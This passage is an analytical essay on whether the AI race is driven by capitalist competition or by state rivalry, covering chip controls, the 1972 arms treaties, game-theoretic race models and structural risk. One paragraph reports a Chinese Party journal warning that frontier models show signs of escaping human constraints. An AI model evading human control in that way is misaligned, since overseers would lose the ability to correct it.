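Alexander applies this tradition to AI and describes how competition between states fuses with competition between capitals. Chips are the clearest example. The Taiwanese company TSMC had 64 per cent of the world market for chip manufacturing in 2024 and made nearly all the most advanced chips. A single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. Because production depends on so few companies, the United States could restrict China's supply by controlling what they export. The trusts Bukharin described did much the same when they refused to sell raw materials to outsiders. The US government also granted $6.6 billion towards TSMC's new factory in Arizona.

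Alexander thinks it entirely plausible that these controls stimulated Chinese research, much as losing its supply of natural rubber in the Second World War led the United States to quickly learn to make a synthetic kind. DeepSeek's efficient model is consistent with this. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek might have done better still with more of those chips.

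Some firms use the rivalry to ask for public money. Two days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, published a letter telling Trump how to win the "AI war". Wang wanted the government to match and then exceed China's funding. Scale AI had large military customers, so it stood to gain if he succeeded. Adam Bry, who runs a drone company and thinks the military should spend billions of dollars on small drones, has said that the only thing worse than a world where both sides have nuclear weapons is one where only the adversary does. Both men may well be sincere, but in these cases firms were encouraging the state to compete, and the state was not yet forcing anything on them.

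Nvidia, whose second-largest market was China, lobbied against a rule that would have required government approval for many exports of AI chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. Alexander infers that the American state still has to negotiate with its own capitalists. This is a bigger problem for the theory than Alexander allows, because in Bukharin's account the firms and the state are partners in one enterprise, and Nvidia wanted to supply the country's main rival. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose company buys such chips, argued publicly for tighter controls.

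American policy since then has only partly fitted Bukharin's account. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, which matches his description of the modern state as a very large shareholder. But in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, and Bukharin would probably not have expected a state to take a share of sales to its rival.

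American companies also buy from China. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) described a report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. Airbnb, DoorDash and others were using Chinese models because they were cheap and worked well, and the chairmen wanted to bar such models from federal contract work. Here the same pressure to cut costs as in Marx's example was working against the aims of the state. Competition between capitals and competition between states are therefore far from completely fused, if they have fused at all.

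Both governments have begun to talk about limits. In early November 2026 Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). His condition states the competitive argument as policy, but it rules out only falling far behind, and the best Chinese open-weight models were still about three months behind the leading American ones. A president who wanted guardrails could have imposed some and still met that condition. Two weeks later Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

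The same month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.

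The essay isn't binding, and the country that is behind has an obvious interest in limits that would slow the leader. Still, the essay weakens the common American argument that restraint is pointless because Beijing doesn't take the danger seriously. Governments willing to accept limits if the other did would make statements like these two, but so would governments that only wanted the other to slow down.

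### Would socialist countries race too?

The philosopher David Chalmers, interviewed by Lovely for the Jacobin cover story, suggested that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI. A reader of the story made the same objection, citing the Soviet Union, which was not capitalist but built nuclear and biological weapons and in 1980 spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States did. It was also no more careful with dangerous technology, as Chernobyl showed. If that is right, rivalry causes the race, and there could still be one after capitalism was abolished.

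Cliff's followers can answer that the Soviet Union was capitalist in the sense that matters, so it isn't a counterexample. But Cliff's main reason for calling it capitalist was that foreign rivals forced it to accumulate. If responding to rivals is enough to make a state capitalist, then every state that races is capitalist by definition, and none could be a socialist counterexample. The theory would be impossible to refute because it would no longer be about capitalism in particular.

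Mandel asked Cliff's party to suppose that it had led a successful revolution in Britain but that the revolution had not spread. The new government would have to invest and arm against hostile neighbours. If this made it state capitalist, no country could escape capitalism on its own, however it organised its factories. If it did not, a state could face the same military pressure as the Soviet Union without being capitalist.

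One can rescue the theory by defining capitalism by who controls the economy instead of by competition with rivals. Cliff also stressed that a bureaucracy controlled the Soviet economy and exploited its workers. On this definition, a state where workers really were in charge would count as socialist, and the theory could predict that it would race less. That prediction is testable in principle, but history offers very few test cases. The best argument that a socialist state would still race comes from Mandel, who held that the Soviet Union was not capitalist. His example of a collectively owned General Motors suggests that such a state would still want the most advanced weapons it could make.

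Mandel does give Marxists some support by pointing out that Rome and Carthage were rivals too, but that their rivalry never drove them to keep reinvesting in better methods of production. The Greek historian Polybius says that the Romans copied a stranded Carthaginian warship and built a hundred like it. That was an arms race, but Rome had no industry producing a better design every few years, so there was much less to keep up with. Capitalism may produce the steady supply of new technology that modern rivals have to match, even if it doesn't cause their rivalry.

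Lovely argued instead that firms and governments want different things. A firm can raise its profits by replacing workers, while a government also has to think about unemployment, stability and its own popularity. The leading AI labs are all companies. Soviet history gives Lovely's distinction some support. In 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the national computer network that the mathematician Viktor Glushkov had designed for running the planned economy, although the United States was already building a network of its own. Rival ministries had resisted Glushkov's network. But the American network was a military project, and the Soviet armed forces got plenty of computers, which suggests that governments compete hardest for technology their militaries want.

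OpenAI's founders worried about Google, not China, and the money that followed came mostly from private investors, so capitalism explains quite a lot about when the race began and who started it. The rivalry between the United States and China better explains why neither government has stopped it. Two socialist superpowers might have developed AI later, but they would probably have raced too if either had decided that AI would decide the next war.

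### Two treaties from 1972

Rival states do sometimes limit themselves. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that turned out very differently.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Each side feared that it would have to build more missiles if the other could shoot them down. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and the two governments cut this to one site in 1974. The United States closed its only site in 1976, while the Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites found in 1983. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

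The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards greatly expanded its secret programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

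The same two states, with the same economic systems, made both the missile defence and biological weapons agreements, so neither capitalism nor rivalry can explain why the first worked so much better. How easily each side could detect violations explains more of the difference. Neither treaty provided for inspectors who could enter a site as Leonard Horner entered factories, but missile defences need huge radars and launch sites that satellites can photograph, while a laboratory growing anthrax looks like one making vaccines. A state that cheated on missile defence would also have needed years to build enough to matter, giving the other side time to respond.

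Biological weapons are an awkward case for the view that rivals' actions force a state to race. Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union continued its own. Some Soviet scientists later said they had believed the Americans were continuing in secret. A mistaken belief about a rival can evidently drive a race as well as a true one, and unilateral restraint does little good if the other side doesn't believe it is real.

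The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't show much trust between the United States and the Soviet Union either. It restricted expensive systems that didn't work very well, and both countries went on to build thousands more warheads. But it survived some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. The United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was far weaker and Washington was more worried about smaller hostile states. If competition alone broke agreements, this one should have failed twenty years earlier.

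AI has features of both cases. The biggest training centres are as hard to hide as a missile radar. Alexander notes that Colossus, Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer, uses as much energy as a city of 250,000 people. Satellite images can reveal a building like that, but not whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. DeepSeek trained a strong model on far fewer specialised chips than its competitors used. Efficiency gains like this make a forbidden project smaller and so easier to hide.

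## What game-theoretic race models explain

Whether rivals keep an agreement depends on what each would gain by breaking it and whether the others would notice. Game theory analyzes this by treating each party as a player who picks its best action, given what the other players are likely to do.

Suppose two labs are each about to release a model. Each can hurry or take care, which means testing the model properly first. The numbers below are payoffs, which measure how good an outcome is for a lab. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

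| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Lab B does, Lab A does better by hurrying. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B takes care, and 2 instead of 1 if B hurries. B is in the same position, so the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both hurry and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had taken care.

Now suppose that hurrying alone pays 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers would avoid a lab that cut corners when its rival didn't.

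| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A hurries | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each lab wants to do whatever the other does. It has two equilibria, one where both labs take care and one where both rush, because in either case neither lab can gain by changing course alone. If A thinks B will take care with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) from taking care and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from rushing, so taking care is better for A if p is above two-thirds.

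Inspectors who could reliably show each lab what the other was doing would solve the problem in the assurance game. Once A is sure that B is taking care, A gets 3 from taking care and 2.5 from hurrying, so it takes care. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspection alone would achieve nothing, because haste yields 1 more than care at every value of p, and A would hurry even if it knew that B was taking care. Inspectors would also need to penalize haste, and any fine above 1 would be enough.

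In both tables, a lab that holds back alone gets a payoff of only 1, which fits the Marxist claim that no lab can do so. The Marxist argument's last premise, that restraint has to bind every lab unless someone removes the competition, is true of the prisoner's dilemma. But in the assurance game, restraint needn't be binding as long as every lab can see that the others are holding back. So whether the premise holds depends on how much a lab would gain by hurrying while its rivals took care.

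### Why a team would cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the founding model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.

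The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is a team's enmity towards its rivals. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival raises its payoff by s × e, so the expected gain is seε/μ. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it was going to win anyway, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en).

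The model has two other cases. If each team knows only its own capability, x, the weaker teams take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes just enough risk to deter the runner-up from trying to overtake it. That amount depends on the strongest team's lead, Δ.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
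| Their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) |

The safety level can't go above 1, and the formulas for disaster hold only while μ is small enough for this limit not to matter. Armstrong and colleagues give others for larger values. With μ = 2, their formulas produce these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability known | Own known | Everyone's known |
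|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

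Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities leads to a worse outcome than knowing nothing. This is consistent with the value of inspectors in the assurance game, because the teams here learn who is ahead rather than who is being careful, and they choose only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does.

The players in this model don't sell anything, pay wages or answer to investors. They race because of enmity, and competition between capitals is only one possible source of it. A firm seen purely as a capital would have an enmity of 1, because bankruptcy is as final for it as a catastrophe. But the people who run the firm would survive its bankruptcy and might not survive the catastrophe, so their enmity should be well below 1 unless they think a rival's AI would be terrible for the world. The model's result therefore depends on whether the player is the capital or the person in charge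 of it. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx treats that person as little more than the capital's representative.

### What would let firms cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when companies would keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They call the payoffs a for joint care, b for lone care, c for lone haste and d for joint haste. A company that expects its rival to take care with probability p should do the same if

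pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Companies are therefore more likely to cooperate if they trust one another more, gain more when both take care, lose less by taking care alone, gain less by hurrying alone, or face a worse outcome when both hurry. Reducing the reward for hurrying alone turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. If the payoff when both hurry fell from 2 to 0.5 instead, each lab would take care when it expected the other to hurry, but would still hurry when it expected the other to take care. So the prospect of a frightening enough disaster can stop both labs from hurrying at once, but one may still hurry while the other takes care.

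Askell and colleagues take their definition of a collective action problem partly from Elster, who defined it as a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating "regardless of what others do". They changed this condition to what each person expects others to do. The change extends the definition beyond situations like the prisoner's dilemma to include distrustful labs in an assurance game, which can solve their problem by changing their expectations.

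Drug companies also gain by being first, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't race to the bottom on safety in the same way, because regulation, liability and customers make them pay for unsafe products. They also compare self-regulation in two other industries. American nuclear operators inspect one another through an institute that has an agreement with the government regulator, which can impose penalties. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has no such agreement and is generally considered less successful. The nuclear operators still had to earn money, so this is some evidence that firms can restrain one another while remaining capitals, provided the state backs the arrangement.

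Askell and colleagues assume that companies want only profit, but they consider this an implausible worst case and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. A Marxist would say that the assumption describes how companies actually behave, because a company that regularly put something else ahead of profit would not remain a capital for long. How long it would last depends on the company, as Safe Superintelligence's years without a product suggest.

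### Races that unfold over time

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, but labs can change course every week. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment, from a complete stop to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, below that maximum. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

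The outcome depends on how the risk of racing compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh express this risk as the constant hazard that would give racing the same value to the firms as the actual risk does. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown. If it is between 0.5 and 1, they may both race or both keep pace with safety, depending on what they expect of each other, as in the assurance game. If it is above 1, slowing down together is still an equilibrium, but racing at full speed whatever happens is not.

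In one example, the hazard is 0.9, and a firm that is slightly ahead considers slowing down for a while against a rival that will race regardless. The firm would get 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits if it slowed down, and 0.3448 if it raced at once. The difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep it racing, even though both firms would be better off if both slowed down.

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both slow down, so they don't face a dilemma. The losses fall on outsiders and don't count in the firms' profits. A Marxist who describes the labs as trapped by competition has to assume that they would prefer a slower race, but a profitable lab that isn't worried might not.

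In this model, firms that would both prefer to slow down can often do so by threatening to race for ever if either breaks away. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new models stay hidden until release. In the middle range of risk, firms cannot sustain a slowdown if the delay before release is too long, because a firm that cheats can build too large a lead before its rival finds out. Information about capabilities therefore reduces the danger, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it increased the danger. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can act on what they learn.

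Impatience also makes racing more likely. Marxist economics could add something here, because a lab that must show investors rapid growth next quarter will care less about profits in ten years than a lab that already has its money. But the model has only two firms and no newcomers, so it leaves out the possibility that a third lab could raise money, ignore the arrangement and disrupt it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) comes closest to measuring how much competition matters. It models three labs during a takeoff, the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The paper assumes that racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario. In the model, a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the period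 to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent.

Gan separates two reasons that labs hurry. They compete for commercial leadership, and each counts only its own stake, although a catastrophe would destroy every lab's. Removing the competition first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The competition's share is 65 per cent when averaged over the order in which the two reasons are removed, and 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent instead of 75.

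Gan didn't observe the strength of the contest, so this is weaker support for a Marxist explanation than it sounds. Gan assumes that labs spend half their computing power on research. The other forces in the model supply less than a tenth of the incentive needed for that, and Gan sets the contest at whatever strength makes up the difference. If labs spend that much partly because their founders are excited about superintelligence, the model's estimate of competition will include the effect of that excitement.

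Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its discoveries immediately, since none could then get ahead. Likewise, Marx's innovator would have earned no extra surplus value if every rival had copied the new method right away. So it matters who owns the discoveries, even in Gan's model, which does not include class. In practice, open-weight models arrive months later, which leaves the leading labs plenty of time to profit from a lead.

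Some recent models concern countries instead of firms. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the loser of a safe race a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W plays the same role as enmity. When it is small, losing is nearly as good as winning, and a country has little reason to accept more danger to go faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has two players, who learn about safety at the same fixed rate. The paper lists as a limitation that the real race may include private companies. This is a large omission for anyone interested in capital, because private companies are building the models.

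There is also a little experimental evidence. In Fernández Domingos and Han's (2026) *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Falling behind made people more likely to choose unsafe development. The results didn't support the preregistered comparison between levels of risk.

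This resembles the pressure on the rivals in Marx's example, who had to act because somebody else was ahead. But the game's rules may have helped produce it. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had language models play the same game, only the winner faced a setback for its unsafe choices, so a player who was behind risked nothing by being reckless unless it caught up. Ordinary people with no shareholders behaved this way, so capitalism evidently isn't necessary for falling behind to make people take risks.

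### Automation and lost customers

The model that John Ganz used to introduce the Marxist argument concerns firms that buy AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe N identical firms, each with L tasks that workers do for a wage. Replacing a worker with AI saves the firm s on that task, but it also cuts spending on the whole industry's products by ℓ, because the worker has less to spend. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and k measures how quickly that cost rises. A firm that automates a share a of its tasks makes a profit of

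Π₀ + L[a(s − ℓ/N) − ka²/2 − (ℓ/N)R],

where Π₀ is its profit if nobody automates and R is the sum of the other firms' shares. The important part is s − ℓ/N, the whole saving minus only one Nth of the lost demand.

In dollars, the paper's illustrative values are seven firms, a wage of $100 per task and an AI cost of $30, saving $70 per task. Each replaced worker cuts demand by $35, of which the firm that automates bears $5. If k is $100, each firm automates (70 − 5)/100, or 65 per cent of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would count the full $35 and automate only 35 per cent. Compared with no automation, that would raise profits by about $6.10 per task, while automating 65 per cent raises them by only about $1.60. A tax of $30 on each automated task, equal to the loss a firm imposes on its rivals, would bring every firm back to 35 per cent.

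A voluntary agreement wouldn't hold, because each firm would still gain by automating more than it had promised. In the extreme case where every task is equally easy to automate, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma if the lost demand is greater than the saving. Each replaces all of its workers, and they all make less money. But if AI is cheap enough for the saving to exceed the lost demand, the owners do best by replacing everyone, and only the workers lose. The conflict is then between capitalists and workers rather than among capitalists, so no agreement among the owners would settle it.

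In Unpopular Front, Ganz calls the paper "just Marx's concept of coercive competition" in conventional language. Ganz is right that the paper and Marx both describe firms acting sensibly and ending up worse off. The paper does not use a labour theory of value, which is consistent with how little Marx's own mechanism depends on it.

Marx's coercion is harder to find in the basic version of The AI Layoff Trap. Other firms' automation appears only in the last term of the profit equation, which the firm can't affect, so its best choice is the same whether its rivals automate everything or nothing. For Marx's employers, a rival's lower price turns profit into a loss, but in this model a firm that automates takes no customers from anyone, and a firm that keeps its workers earns less but need not fail. Competition causes harm because it spreads the cost of each firm's layoffs over the others, whereas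 a monopolist would bear the whole cost and automate less.

One extension of the model is closer to Marx. If AI also lets firms produce more, each firm hopes to take a larger share of the market, but these gains cancel out when all firms do the same, much as extra surplus value disappears in Marx's account.

Ganz concedes that the problem of lost demand is nearer to Keynes than to Marx, but it also has a Marxist history. In *How To Make No Sense of Marx*, Mandel (1989) responds to Elster on a puzzle in Marx, that each capitalist wants only his own workers to accept low wages. Elster sees assumptions that can't all be true at once. Mandel replies that price competition forces each capitalist to treat his workers' wages as a cost, whatever he thinks about total demand. He adds that small firms are slower than big ones to accept higher wages because they fear losing market share. This fits the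 model's finding that many small firms over-automate more than a few large firms do.

This automation may increase the prize the labs compete for, but the model does not specify how a lab would respond to its rivals.

### Where the payoffs come from

Marxists often object that game theory takes payoffs as given. The tables assign a payoff of 4 to a lab that rushes alone, but the lab can get that payoff only if somebody can own a model, keep the profits and leave other people to bear most of the harm. Mandel objected to Elster more generally that individuals don't exist apart from their social conditions. On this view, a worker who needs money for food and a lab owner looking for a return differ in their social conditions, not just in their tastes.

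A change of ownership can change the labs' payoffs even if the number of labs stays the same. Suppose that each lab that rushes does 1.5 worth of harm to outsiders. A publicly owned lab that counted the harm it caused would value rushing alone at 2.5 instead of 4, and rushing when the other lab also rushes at 0.5 instead of 2. It would then do better by taking care, whatever the other lab did. But a law that made private labs pay for the harm would have the same effect, and a lab owned by one country's public might ignore harm to foreigners. The example supports the Marxist point that ownership shapes the payoffs, but not the further claim that only a change of ownership can alter them.

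Game-theoretic models can include property and class. In *Analytical Marxism* (1986), a collection he edited, Roemer describes a model in which people start with different amounts of property and make the best of what they have. Some end up hiring workers and others working for them, so class is a result of the model instead of an assumption. In *Rational Choice Marxism*, Wood criticized this whole approach and objected that its supporters were claiming writers who rejected the label. But Roemer's model does at least show that leaving ownership out of a race model is a choice.

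Modellers can answer that Marxists assume the dilemma they ought to demonstrate. Knowing that labs compete isn't enough to determine whether they face the first table or the second. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are always profit-seeking rivals, but whether they race depends on the size of the risk. Elster gives an example in which competing firms should do the opposite of one another. If wages are likely to rise, a firm may want to look for labour-saving machines. But if all the other firms find such machines, wages won't rise and the search will have been a waste.

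Marx derives the dilemma from costs and prices rather than assuming it. His example can be treated as a game between an employer and a rival, who each choose between an old and a new method. An employer who innovates alone makes three shillings a day per worker, and one who keeps the old method alone loses a shilling. If both make the same choice, each makes one shilling. The new method is therefore more profitable whatever the rival does.

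A Marxist account of the labs would need similar estimates of what a lab would lose by testing for three more months while its rivals carried on, and what it would gain by releasing at once while they waited. The rapid fall in the price of old capabilities suggests that the loss could be large. The gain is much less certain, and its size determines whether the labs face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

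### Can capitalists cooperate?

Elster tried to combine Marxism with game theory, first in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982) and then in an essay in Analytical Marxism. He wrote that capital has no "eyes that see and hands that move", so a Marxist who says that capitalists acted together has to explain why none of them left the effort to the others.

Elster considered several explanations for cooperation in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma. People who work together may come to care about one another, which can turn the game into an assurance game. They may also be less than fully rational, or they may expect to meet again and fear retaliation. Elster thought solidarity was a realistic explanation for early trade unions. He thought it would be hard to assume that capitalists act from anything but self-interest, which leaves repeated interaction as the natural explanation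 for their cooperation.

Suppose the labs play the prisoner's dilemma every quarter, and each promises to take care until the other hurries, then to hurry in every later quarter. If both keep the promise, each gets 3 a quarter. A lab that breaks it first gets 4 that quarter and 2 in every later one. If a payoff next quarter is worth d times as much as the same payoff now, keeping the promise is worth 3/(1 − d) and breaking it is worth 4 + 2d/(1 − d), so the promise is worth keeping if d is at least a half. Most companies value next quarter's profits at far more than half of this quarter's, so labs that care only about profit could still hold back. Inspectors also help, because a lab can't punish haste it doesn't see.

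Elster's conditions for this kind of cooperation are that the players don't know when the game will end, that they care about long-term gains and that they know one another's motives. The first condition is a problem for AI if the labs believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will win for good, because the game then has a last round in which no lab has future gains to protect. Each will hurry in that round, and if they know when it is coming, they have no reason to hold back in the round before it either, although Elster notes that people in long experiments often cooperate for a good while even when they know the end date. Askell and colleagues think very rapid progress would similarly make the race more like a game that companies play only once. Believing that the race has a finish line may therefore damage cooperation more than the desire for profit does, since firms that expected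 to keep selling models for decades would have good reason to avoid a ruinous race.

Combining the approaches also means deciding who the players are. Elster warned that a firm's decisions may come from bargaining inside it rather than from a single rational person. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, for example, the board, the employees and Microsoft wanted different things. A model that treated OpenAI as one player would not explain why Altman came back. A Marxist model could treat a lab's owners, managers and workers as separate players and be used to examine which of them would gain from haste.

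The state is another player. In 1850 Marx called it a "mutual insurance" that protects the capitalist class from its own members as well as from the workers. On this view, a government might fine a hasty lab because AI companies as a group, or capitalists in other industries, needed protection from it. Elster thought governments are more independent than this, but accepted that they depend on prosperous businesses for taxes. A government that expected much of its future revenue to come from AI would have its own reason to hesitate to fine the lab.

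## Structural risk and competition in general

A government may hesitate to fine a hasty lab because it needs the tax revenue, even though neither wants a disaster. AI policy researchers call this kind of danger structural risk because it comes from the actors' incentives. The idea is close to the Marxist premise that changing the people in charge would change little. But most writers on structural risk blame competition of every kind, between armies and political parties as well as firms, and treat capitalism as one example.

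### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because people working on AI policy usually sorted harms into just two categories, accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, somebody uses a working system to do harm, for example by faking a voice to commit fraud. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to a careless engineer or a malicious user.

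Nuclear deterrence offers an example of a risk that is neither accident nor misuse. Suppose AI becomes good enough at analysing sensor data for one country to find another's missile submarines. The second country can no longer count on being able to strike back after a surprise attack, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire first. The software has worked as intended, nobody has used it for a crime, and the war that follows might not involve AI at all. Dismissing one engineer or one general would barely reduce the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

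In the submarine case AI changes people's situation, whereas in the AI race people's situation changes how they build AI. Uber's fatal self-driving crash in early 2018 illustrates this. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

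The Uber case is almost a Marxist example, since the pressure came from rival products and from a boss deciding where to put the firm's money. Yet Uber's competitors were in the same market, and none of their test cars had killed a pedestrian. Most disasters mix incentives with incompetence or bad intentions, and calling a disaster structural doesn't establish how much each contributed or which structure is to blame.

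### What lasts under competition

Dafoe, a political scientist, had already suggested an answer in a 2015 academic article on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices do. Many historians and sociologists had rejected this view because, when they looked closely at how machines were developed, they found people with competing ideas making decisions. Dafoe thought both sides could be right at different scales. Each actor may be free to choose, but economic and military competition limits which choices survive.

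In a February 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, recalled a saying that technology only opens a door and replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage from a new tool, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. He mentioned farming, which spread long before anyone worked for wages in a factory, even though it probably made the median person's health and welfare worse for thousands of years.

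Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* offers some evidence for this among modern states. They argue that competition between countries makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology, to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. Many of those countries were capitalist, though, so this shows that rivalry between states has an effect beyond that of rivalry between firms. It doesn't show that rivalry between states would have the same effect without competing firms.

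Critics say that talk of inevitability keeps citizens from imagining a different future. Dafoe answers that reformers who are naive about what is possible will waste their effort on changes the system resists. This is reasonable, though also convenient for someone who works for one of the competitors. His own career fits the theory awkwardly, since he told 80,000 Hours that a lot depends on the character of a few individuals at pivotal moments, and that he joined DeepMind to be of more use to two of them, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Perhaps individuals can change the next five years even if they can't change the next five hundred. If so, the theory excuses labs less than it seems to, because the important decisions about AI may all fall within a few years.

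### Moloch

The best-known statement of the general view is Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god whom Allen Ginsberg, in his poem "Howl", blames for the miseries of modern life. Alexander uses the name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it would prefer a different one. He gives fourteen examples, including arms races, corporate welfare and cancer.

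One of them is about fish farming, and *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory*, a set of slides on the essay, reproduces its figures. A thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so with all of them polluting, none earns anything. If every farm ran a filter costing $300 a month, each would earn $700. But an owner who turns the filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 from the added pollution, while the other 999 farms also lose $1 each. When only one owner still runs a filter, that owner loses $299 a month and every other owner earns $1.

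The owners in this story want profit, but a thousand families who fished to eat would have the same reason to save on filters. Separate ownership matters, though, because a single owner of the whole lake, or a village council that could punish polluters, would keep every filter running. So the trap can exist without capitalism, but it requires people to independently control parts of something they share.

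Another of the traps is nearly the same as John Ganz's example of the benevolent boss. A sweatshop owner would like to pay workers more but would lose the business to cheaper rivals. In a passage that *Notes From Moloch* quotes, Scott Alexander admits to knowing very little about Marx but says Marx understood this "very very well", and that people who reduce the theory to greedy capitalists do it a disservice. He still calls capitalism only "a piece of it, even a big piece".

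In the essay, Scott Alexander predicts that competitors will give up everything they value except winning. Spare resources, physical limits and cooperation have prevented this so far, but he expects technology to weaken all of them. Mowshowitz (2019), in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, objects that the prediction requires near-perfect competition, with many sellers, identical products and free entry, and that real markets rarely meet these conditions. Coffee growers don't go on selling coffee that poisons their customers, and most employers pay more than the law requires.

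On this argument, frontier labs should have considerable room to spend on safety, because there are few of them, their products differ, and a newcomer needs billions of dollars. Mowshowitz makes an exception for artificial general intelligence, which he thinks could wipe out what people value in a way that ordinary markets haven't. But that exception concerns what the machine might do once built, and it doesn't mean that the companies building it compete harder than coffee growers do.

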